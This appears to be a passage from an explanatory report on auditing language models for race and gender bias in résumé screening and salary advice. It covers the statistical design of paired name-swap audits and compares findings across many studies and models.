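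Race had a less consistent effect on salaries. Of 30 comparisons between racial groups for the ordinary recruiter, 19 were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. The groups' résumés also listed different affiliations, which could explain even a clear difference. When the researchers asked four models to identify the applicant's group, the models recognized the White versions as White only 8% of the time, mostly because they said they could not tell.

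The other tasks showed differences that were smaller or harder to interpret. The first job suggested was managerial 0.5 to 2 percentage points more often for men than for women. Recommendations used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, but much of this repeated words the researchers had put in the résumés.

### Separating the name from the wording

The main experiment can't show whether the models paid men more for their names or for descriptions such as "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 300 of the résumés, in White and Black versions. They combined each name line, meaning the name, title and pronouns, with each set of descriptions:

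| | Women's descriptions | Men's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name line | A | B |
| Man's name line | C | D |

If the letters stand for average salary estimates, the effect of the name line is the average of C − A and D − B. The effect of the descriptions is the average of B − A and D − C. The two effects add up to D − A, the full gap between the original male and female versions.

The next table gives both effects as percentages of the average for the original female versions. A positive number means the male name line or description raised the estimate, and an asterisk marks effects that chance could easily explain.

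| Model | Recruiter: name line | Recruiter: descriptions | Senior expert: name line | Senior expert: descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | 1.03 | −0.19* | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.45* | 1.51 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 0.47* | 2.85 |

The male descriptions raised the estimate in all eight cases. The male name line clearly raised it in four, where it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. Those shares are imprecise because there were only 300 résumés.

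The effect of the name line is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the effect of the descriptions, because changing the name changed nothing about the job. The descriptions are more ambiguous because a "technical lead" may have done different work from a "people manager", and an employer could reasonably pay the two differently. A language model generated the descriptions, and the researchers did not check how strongly people associate them with women or men.

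Several of the models are also old, so the percentages may not apply to the models that employers use now. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by the time of the second experiment, and the technical reports that Keita and colleagues cite for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek date from 2023 and 2024. The requests did not include an employer or vacancy, so the estimates are not salary offers.

### Signals that remain without a name

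An employer who deletes the name, title and pronouns removes one possible source of unequal treatment. In the second experiment, though, the descriptions affected salaries even when the name line stayed the same. For GPT-4o-mini, the name line had no clear effect, so deleting it would probably have done little to narrow the salary gap.

Other details on a résumé, such as membership in a society for Black engineers or a language spoken at home, can reveal an applicant's group more directly. Keita and colleagues cite earlier research in which some applicants removed or reworded such memberships to avoid discrimination, which means they lose the chance to mention relevant experience. Writing style is harder to remove. Young and Matthews cite a study of nine open models in which the prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after identifying details were removed.

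A model may still assume an applicant's race after the signals are deleted. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered that the user's race was unknown, but the two smaller models assumed that nearly every user was White.

An employer could go further and have software rewrite every application in the same style. This might remove dialect and gendered adjectives, but it could also remove evidence of ability, especially for jobs that involve writing.

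## How many pairs an audit of a language model needs

Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, warn that an employer who receives both versions of an application may compare them directly, which probably reduces the discrimination the study finds. Fictitious applications can also give the employer a false picture of who is looking for work, and even make the job harder to fill.

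None of this applies to a language model that reads each version in a fresh session. An auditor can also collect thousands of pairs cheaply and repeat any of them. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 48,048 applications without involving any employers.

### Temperature and repeated runs

A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers vary by chance. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the more likely answer.

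A model set to a temperature of zero should always give the same answer to the same request, but in practice it may not. Gao and colleagues used this setting and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a page of developer documentation, results are not fully deterministic even at zero. The AI company Thinking Machines sent a model one request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different completions.

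Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the resulting changes look random to them.

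These tiny differences matter only when two answers are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices that a small model made alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all of them among the 4% where the top two tokens were closest. Earlier measurements it cites range from 0.3% to 1.3%. If yes-or-no answers changed 1.3% of the time, about 2.6% of pairs would get different answers even if the name had no effect. An auditor can measure the actual rate by submitting identical copies of an application and counting how often the answers differ.

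### A worked example

Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model gave both versions the same answer in 22,628 pairs. In the other 1,396, called discordant pairs, it advanced only one version, the White-named one in 953 pairs and the Black-named one in 443.

A pair in which both versions advance adds one to each group's total, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's rate from the other's. The callback gap therefore depends only on the discordant pairs:

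(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the uneven split. If the name made no difference on balance, each discordant pair would be like a coin flip. We would expect 698 pairs to go each way, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or about 19. The actual count of 953 is nearly 14 standard deviations too high. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance, usually with a small correction that subtracts 1 from the difference:

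(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

The standard error of the gap is

√(953 + 443 − (953 − 443)² / 24,024) / 24,024 ≈ 0.155 points

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 1.8 to 2.4 points.

A user who tries the same test with 50 pairs should expect about three discordant pairs, since about 5.8% of pairs are discordant. Of those three, about two would favor the White name and one the Black name. In roughly one in six tests of this size, more pairs would favor the Black name than the White name, and in about one in five the result would be a tie.

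Three pairs are too few for a significant result, because even if all three favored White names, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided a quarter of the time. The user would need at least six discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and would get a significant result less than 1% of the time.

The choice of formula also matters when there are few discordant pairs. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the test has considerably less power with the correction than without it. With 1,396 discordant pairs, the two versions give almost the same answer.

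### Calculating the number of pairs

If D is the share of pairs that are discordant and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of a small gap is about √(D / n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true gap G must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), so

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / G²

With GPT-3.5's figures, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0212², or about 1,000 pairs. It assumes that the pairs are independent, that the model judges each version once and that the auditor makes only one comparison.

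Comparing two separate groups of applicants would take about 2,850 applications per group at GPT-3.5's callback rates, according to the unpaired formula used earlier for one recruiter. Pairing two versions of the same résumé lowers that number because the résumé's quality affects both versions alike.

An auditor who wants to show that any gap is smaller than 1 point needs a different calculation. If the true gap is zero and D is again 5.8%, the number of pairs for an 80% chance of success is

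(1.645 + 1.28)² × 0.058 / 0.01² ≈ 5,000

The 1.645 is the cutoff for each of two one-sided tests at the 5% level. To succeed, the audit must rule out both a gap of more than 1 point in favor of White names and the same gap in favor of Black names. The 1.28 allows a 10% chance of failing each test, or 20% in total.

Both formulas depend on D, which ranged from 2.3% to 15.2% across the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested.

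| Share of pairs that are discordant | Pairs to detect a 2-point gap | Pairs to detect a 1-point gap | Pairs to rule out a gap above 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 450 | 1,800 | 1,950 |
| 5.8% | 1,140 | 4,560 | 4,970 |
| 15.2% | 2,970 | 11,900 | 13,000 |

In *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016) point out that researchers can rarely know these shares in advance. With a language model, a pilot run of a few hundred pairs will give a rough estimate of them.

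The analysis must also compare the two versions within each pair. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding fluent Spanish to a résumé affected the decisions of an open model, QwQ-32B. Over 1,175 pairs, the model advanced the Spanish-speaking version 4.0 percentage points more often. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points, but the width of that interval matches a calculation that treats the two versions as separate groups. The paper's paired test gave a p-value of 0.0000006, which implies an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.6 points. The same mismatch probably explains why a third of the 52 effects reported as significant have intervals that include zero.

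Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) say in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that general-purpose fairness software can lose power in the same way, because its designers built it for a single population of real applicants.

### When pairs are not independent

An audit with thousands of pairs may contain much less evidence than the number suggests, because many of the pairs share a job advert, a résumé or a name. Lahey and Beasley allow for this by multiplying the required sample by

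1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of items in each cluster, for instance pairs per advert. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results within a cluster are, and usually lies between 0 and 1. Without a pilot study, they suggest values from 0.10 to 0.30. With four pairs per advert, the 1,000 pairs in the example would become 1,300 to 1,900.

Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each of 6,006 adverts. To allow for pairs sharing an advert, they drew random samples of whole adverts 2,000 times, recalculated the gap each time and took the range that held the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-3.5 this range was 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as the simple formula gave, so sharing an advert made almost no difference. This is probably because a demanding advert lowers the chances of both versions in a pair, so its effect cancels out when they are compared.

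Large clusters can reduce the effective sample size far more. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments, had 8,387 scores but only 63 test items, or about 133 scores per item. Even with an ICC of 0.066, the scores provided about as much information as 870 independent ones.

Results are also clustered by name, and resampling adverts does not account for this. If an audit like this one used 20 names per group, and the model's response varied between names in the same group with a standard deviation of 1 point, the interval for GPT-3.5 would widen from 1.8–2.4 points to about 1.4–2.8.

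One remedy is a statistical model with random effects, which estimates how much results vary from name to name and résumé to résumé and widens the interval accordingly. Vohra and Ravikiran used this method with 12 base profiles in each field and 40 name pairs. When they left out each name pair and each profile in turn, no main estimate moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. The particular names mattered little in their data, though they acknowledge that 12 profiles give only limited support for conclusions about applications in general.

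A simpler remedy is to average the results for each name and compare the averages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for each entity it tests, because with about 2 billion data points, almost any difference would otherwise be statistically significant.

Using more résumés is better still. Lahey and Beasley warn of "template bias", which occurs when a study uses only a few standard résumés and so measures how employers respond to those particular combinations of schools, jobs and skills. They recommend software that assembles each résumé at random from many parts.

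Repeating the same pairs is a poor substitute. Suppose the effect of a name varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points, and random variation between runs adds another 22. An auditor can afford 5,000 paired runs:

| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 5,000 résumés, one run each | √(10² / 5,000 + 22² / 5,000) ≈ 0.34 points |
| 100 résumés, 50 runs each | √(10² / 100 + 22² / 5,000) ≈ 1.05 points |

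The number of runs is the same, but the second design has three times the error because it covers only 100 résumés.

Repetition makes more sense if the auditor only wants to know how a model treats a fixed set of résumés. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes for AI tests in general between a model's score on the questions in a test and its expected score on similar questions, which is more uncertain.

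### Testing many models or groups

If none of 14 models has a gap, 14 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 14 models, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. Two of the models' race gaps that were significant on their own did not meet this stricter threshold. With the correction, an auditor of 14 models would need about 1,800 pairs per model, rather than 1,000, to have the same chance of detecting GPT-3.5's gap.

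An auditor who would accept a few false alarms in order to get more findings can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three fields and three forms of answer. The method sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 0.05 / 36, the second with 2 × 0.05 / 36 and so on. Every result up to the last p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, but none of the 36 met its threshold.

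A correction for multiple testing has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left out of the write-up. Yashwant and colleagues ran 90 tests on a single matching system. Without a correction, they should have expected four or five false alarms from a system that treated everyone alike.

An auditor who checks after every hundred pairs and stops at the first significant result also has many chances of a false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues, who tested up to 190 possible influences on each model, used a rule that requires stronger evidence to declare an effect early. For a single test at the 5% level, the rule would require a p-value below 0.0001 after a quarter of the pairs and below 0.006 after half. The early checks saved about a third of the requests, partly because the researchers also abandoned tests that had almost no chance of reaching significance.

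### "Not significant" and "no gap"

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the audit was too small. With 500 pairs, an auditor would miss a gap like GPT-3.5's about half the time. Suppose such an audit measures a gap of 1 point, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 3.1. That result is compatible with both no gap and a gap larger than GPT-3.5's. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which studies a different kind of bias test, recommends reporting a null result as underpowered if the test could not reliably have detected the smallest effect of interest.

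To support a claim of no meaningful gap, the auditor needs an equivalence test. Before the data come in, the auditor sets a margin, which is the largest gap they would treat as negligible. The test shows equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves out 5% at one end.

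GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model in the same audit, had a gap of 0.14 points in favor of Black names. The 90% interval, calculated from the discordant pairs, runs from about 0.4 points in favor of Black names to 0.2 in favor of White names. With a margin of 1 point set in advance, this result would therefore have supported a claim of no meaningful average gap for these names and adverts.

Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the disparities in an earlier study of charitable aid. For ratings from 1 to 5, the margin was 0.090 points. The models rated Black-named job applicants 0.047 points higher on average, and the upper end of the 90% interval was 0.084, just inside the margin.

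The 95% interval for the same result ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so before correction for multiple comparisons the difference was also significantly above zero. Both findings can be true, because a gap can be real and still smaller than the margin. But because the margin came from an earlier study, a gap below it is only shown to be smaller than the one reported there. Whether 0.09 points is negligible depends on how many applicants are close enough to the cutoff for it to change their result.

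For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions, and the first sample was too small to exclude a gap of that size. The researchers added 12,000 ranked applications, which lowered the bound from 0.174 to 0.052 positions. They disclosed that they decided to add these after seeing the first result.

### Planted disparities

An audit can also report no gap because of a mistake, such as a program that mixes up the group labels. To check for this, the auditor can add a known gap to the data, called a planted disparity, and see whether the usual analysis recovers it. In a yes-or-no audit, the auditor could select 2% of all pairs, using only pairs in which both versions advanced, and change the Black-named version's answer to "no". The measured gap should then move by 2 percentage points toward White names.

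Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their rankings of emergency-room cases:

| Planted disparity, in rank positions | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger planted disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The most important disparity to rule out was 0.067 positions, so the check gives reason to trust the software but not the audit's ability to detect a gap of that size. Because the disparities were planted in the answers, the check also can't show whether the model associated the names with race.

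An auditor can also check whether the analysis produces false alarms. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), a paper on searching for patterns in a model's errors, shuffles the errors 50,000 times so that any pattern found afterward must be false. In a name audit, the auditor could randomly swap the White and Black labels within each pair and rerun the whole analysis many times. If much more than 5% of the reruns produce a significant gap, the analysis is flawed.

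### Statistical and practical size

In a large enough audit, almost any gap will be statistically significant. At GPT-3.5's rate of discordance, 24,024 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.44 points, and a million pairs would give the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.07 points. Because the p-value depends on both the size of the gap and the number of pairs, readers need the gap itself and its confidence interval to judge whether it matters.

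If a model screens a million applications, half from each group, a 1-point gap in selection rates means 5,000 fewer applications advance from one group than from the other. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's. If the model advances about half of all applications, a 1-point gap gives a ratio of 0.98. If it advances only 5%, the same gap means rates of 5.5% and 4.5% and a ratio of 0.82, close to the four-fifths threshold.

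The net gap can also understate how many people a name affects. At GPT-3.5's rates, about 19,800 of 500,000 applications with Black names would fail but would have advanced with a White name, and about 9,200 would do the reverse. The callback gap is the difference, about 10,600, although about 29,000 decisions changed in total. Some of those changes may come from variation between runs rather than from the names, and the auditor would need to compare results for identical applications to estimate how many.

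## What name-swapping audits of language models have found

Researchers who swap names on applications have found that some language models favor White names, some favor Black names, some favor men, some favor women, and some show no measurable preference. Most of the gaps are small. The results conflict less than they seem to because the teams asked the models for different things.

### The first audits

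Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a long list of numbers and give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A search tool can then rank résumés by how similar their lists are to a job description's, without using a chatbot to evaluate them.

Two researchers put names associated with Black and White women and men on more than 500 résumés and used language models to compare the résumés with more than 500 job descriptions from nine occupations. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of the tests, according to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024). Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* adds that résumés with Black men's names fared especially badly.

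Keita and colleagues report that the models favored women's names in 11.1% of cases, or three of 27 tests (three models in nine occupations). Men's names did better in 14 tests, and the other ten showed no clear difference. Each test counts equally, so a tiny but statistically significant gap adds as much to the total as a large one.

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score résumés under different names, and the scores partly followed stereotypes. When they asked it to write résumés instead, it gave women less experience and added signs of an immigrant background, such as foreign degrees, to the résumés of people with Asian and Hispanic names.

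Other early studies disagreed. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models scored men's résumés lower. Young and Matthews cite a study in which hiring emails favored White over Hispanic applicants. They also cite one with 750,000 requests, in which hiring and salary recommendations favored White women's names. Researchers also disagree about what some of these studies found. Gao and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by Veldanda and colleagues as finding no detectable bias by race or gender, while Gaebler and colleagues cite it as finding disparities in the opposite direction from those they found themselves.

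### Real applications for teaching jobs

Most early audits used invented or scraped résumés. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, and first checked how GPT-3.5 rated the actual applicants. GPT-3.5 gave its top rating, a 5, to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White ones. But White applicants were more likely to get at least a 4, and there was almost no difference in how often each group got at least a 3.

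The sample was too small to explain these reversals. It included about 360 Black, 312 White and 80 Hispanic applicants, and 23% of all applicants received a 5. Suppose exactly 23% of the Black and White applicants did, so that the impact ratio was 1. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm would be

√(0.77 / (0.23 × 360) + 0.77 / (0.23 × 312)) ≈ 0.14

and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.76 to 1.32. For Hispanic and White applicants, it would run from 0.64 to 1.57. Even perfectly equal rates in this sample could not have ruled out a true ratio below the four-fifths threshold. More applicants would have narrowed the interval, but the ratio would still have mixed the model's behavior with differences in qualifications.

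The researchers therefore made eight versions of every application, one for a woman and one for a man in each of four racial groups. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's college or a historically Black college would have contradicted some of the new names. When asked for an applicant's race and gender, the models usually gave the intended answer more than 90% of the time.

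This experiment covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic versions higher than White ones, though the racial gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. A later version of the study covered 11 models, and the differences were often only a few percentage points, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication.

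To test whether the models were matching teachers to a racially diverse school district, the researchers replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia and ran GPT-3.5 again. The pattern remained, as it did when they reworded the request, left out the interviews or told the model to follow federal guidance on discrimination.

Removing names and pronouns from the real applications hardly changed the impact ratios, so names were not the main source of the differences between the real groups. Those differences could have come from qualifications or from other details that suggest race and gender.

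### Race and gender in combination

A test that looks at race and gender separately can miss a penalty for one combination of the two. Suppose a model gives these average scores to equally qualified applicants:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 79 | 80.5 |
| White | 81 | 80 | 80.5 |

The racial averages are equal, but a Black man scores a point less than a White man with the same résumé.

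In a *PNAS Nexus* study, An and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-3.5, to score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable White men. At some cutoffs, these differences would change a candidate's chance of advancing by about 1 to 3 percentage points. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) recommends that employers check for bias across combinations of race and gender before they rely on a tool.

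### Fourteen models and 6,007 adverts

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models of different ages the same task. They drew 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs, chosen to resemble those of the large employers that Kline and colleagues had tested, and dropped one with missing details. For each advert, they created four matched pairs using names from the two best-known American correspondence studies. For the gender test, they compared men and women with names from the same racial group, which gave 48,048 pairs per model.

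In this table, a positive race gap favors White names and a positive gender gap favors men. Both are in percentage points. An asterisk marks gaps that were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Model | Release | Share advanced in race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
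| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | Not tested |
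| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later. The correction doesn't affect the main result.

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favored White names, and its gap of 2.12 points was close to the 2.1-point gap at large American employers. Of the 13 later models, seven favored Black names after the correction, and the other six showed no clear gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favored men, while nine of the 12 later models tested favored women and three showed no clear gap after the correction.

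GPT-3.5 advanced nearly everyone, so its impact ratio for race was about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. But it rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names, making the first group about a quarter more likely to be turned down. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only about a quarter of applications. It advanced about 22% of men and 28% of women, a gap of 5.80 points and a ratio of 0.79, just below the threshold.

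GPT-oss-120b's results are hard to interpret because it advanced 13% of applications in the race test and 45% in the gender test, though both tests used the same adverts and instruction. The difference suggests that something else changed between the tests, but Gao and colleagues do not explain it.

### Whether later training reversed the gap

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment, the later stage of training, explains the change. In their account, the oldest model reproduced a preference for White names from its training text. Alignment first pushed models toward favoring minority names, then toward neutrality as the methods matured.

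The evidence for the first step is weak because GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023, and it behaved differently in other audits. It rated women and minorities higher in the study by Gaebler and colleagues, while in the study by An and colleagues it rated women higher but Black men lower. Its preference changes with the task, so that preference can't simply be a property of models from 2023.

The two teams may have tested the same version. OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times without changing its name, and Gaebler and colleagues used the January 2024 version. Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023 but do not identify the version. By 2026, requests for "GPT-3.5-turbo" normally went to the January 2024 version. If Gao and colleagues tested that one, their comparison includes no 2023 model.

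The later models do not move steadily toward neutrality either. The average gap in favor of Black names was 1.03 points for models from 2024, 0.53 for those from 2025 and 0.86 for those from 2026. The gaps for OpenAI's three main models did get closer to zero, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black names.

Gao and colleagues also point out that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, as they would be if the same training had shifted both. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.3, but it drops to −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so there is no evidence of a common cause in the later models.

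Alignment could still be responsible. A better test would compare the same model before and after this training, which is possible because some developers of open models publish both versions. That would remove the effect of model size, which might be large in the table, since the smaller Llama model had a race gap of 3.01 points and the larger one 0.16.

The researchers also turned off reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini, the step in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. An employer might well leave it on, and that could make the gap larger or smaller. The near-zero result therefore applies to quick one-word answers from a small version of GPT-5.4.

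### Women for the interview, men for the salary

The direction of gender bias depends heavily on whether researchers ask models about selection or pay. Models mostly favor women when they choose or rate candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between two résumés for the same job, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. Rozado ran each comparison again with the names swapped, so neither gender had better résumés. The models chose the woman about 57% of the time, and every model favored women overall.

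Questions about pay tend to produce the opposite result. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) describes two experiments on salary advice. In the first, stating that a candidate was male raised the recommended salary by an average of $2,408 (95% interval: $2,097 to $2,720). The difference appeared in all six combinations of occupation and age.

The second experiment used only names to signal gender and sent 20,000 requests to each of four models. All four recommended higher salaries for men than for women, by 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher salary recommendation than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time with the smallest gap and about 65% with the largest.

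These studies used different models and candidates, so the contrast between selection and pay could be a coincidence. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) makes that less likely. It found that the model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her as better qualified, but recommended a lower salary for her.

The two kinds of question may draw on different things a model has learned. Men earn more than women on average, and a model that estimates a salary may reproduce that pattern from its training text. A request to accept or reject a candidate looks more like a decision about fairness, so alignment training may influence the answer more. None of these experiments tests that explanation.

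An employer therefore can't assume that a tool suggests pay fairly because an audit found no discrimination in how it screens applicants. A woman could be more likely to get an interview and still receive a lower offer.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

A gender gap can also change direction from one occupation to another. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan examined this in 98 American occupations in *Automating inequality?* (*PNAS*, November 2026). They tested six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek 3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*).

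The researchers had the models write 35,280 résumés, or 60 per model for each occupation, and randomly varied the gender in the request. They then asked the models to evaluate the résumés. Most audits start with a finished résumé, but many applicants now use a model to write theirs. This design could detect bias in both the writing and the evaluation.

The models more often described women than men as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a separate program could identify the intended gender from the remaining wording in 81% of cases.

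The gap between the models' scores for men and women depended on the share of women in the occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, and higher by about the same amount where more than 80% are. Across all 98 occupations, the average gap was close to zero.

When the researchers used the scores to simulate a first round of selection, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass in the occupations with the fewest women. A small difference in scores can have this effect because many candidates are close to the cutoff. If half of the men pass and scores follow a bell curve, lowering women's scores by 0.12 standard deviations reduces their pass rate to about 45%.

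Part of the gap came from the evaluation itself, since models scored the same document differently when researchers changed only the stated gender. The wording of the résumés also contributed, so a woman could be disadvantaged both when a model wrote her résumé and when a model evaluated it.

When the researchers stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women, the difference reached about $186. The results were less uniform when names indicated gender. In the occupations with especially large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended less for women, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

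Asking the models to be gender-neutral made little difference. Asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). Adding more detail about education and experience made the generated résumés more alike, but the bias in evaluation remained.

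The researchers registered their plans in advance. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) lists gender differences in the generated résumés and in screening rates as the main outcomes. Salary is not one of them, so the salary result is more exploratory, though it agrees with the other pay studies.

Carrasco Farré thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other, since a model can look fair on average and be unfair in every occupation. This fits Gaebler and colleagues' finding that women were rated higher in teaching, a mostly female occupation. But it doesn't explain why models favored women across the 70 professions that Rozado tested. It also doesn't address race, which the Bocconi study did not vary.

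The same problem could affect audits that report only averages. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no gender gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues, yet its decision differed between the man and the woman in 3,422 of 48,048 pairs, with 1,738 favoring the man and 1,684 the woman. These differences could be random, or the model could have favored men for some jobs and women for others. The researchers could find out by sorting their results for more than 6,000 adverts by occupation.

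### Comparing the audits

| Study | Models | Signal | Output | Group favored | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Names | Similarity to a job description | White people, men | White names in 85% of tests |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, later 11 | Names, titles, pronouns | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women, minorities | Often a few points |
| An and colleagues | 5 | Names | Score | Women, but not Black men | About 1 to 3 points |
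| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Names | Yes or no | White people, men | About 2 points |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 later models | Names | Yes or no | Black people, women, or neither | Up to 3.0 points by race, 5.8 by gender |
| Rozado | 22 | First names | Choice between two | Women | Chosen about 57% of the time |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | Names, pronouns, descriptions | Salary | Men | 1.0% to 2.8% |
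| *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* | 4 | Names | Salary | Men | 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations |
| Bocconi study | 6 | Stated gender | Score | Depends on occupation | About 2.7% either way |
| Bocconi study | 6 | Stated gender | Salary | Men | 1.6% |

Much of the disagreement between audits about gender comes from whether they tested selection or pay. Excluding embedding models, the selection audits in the table found a preference for men only for GPT-3.5 in one study and for some occupations in another, while all three salary studies found that models favored men.

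The racial results are harder to explain. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that measure how similar two texts are rather than answer questions, so the models may have had little of the training that shapes a chatbot's judgments. That could explain why they favored White names when most later chatbots did not. But An and colleagues found that chatbots penalized Black men too, and Gao and colleagues published race results only for men and women combined. Separate results for Black men from Gao and colleagues' study would show whether the two studies disagree.

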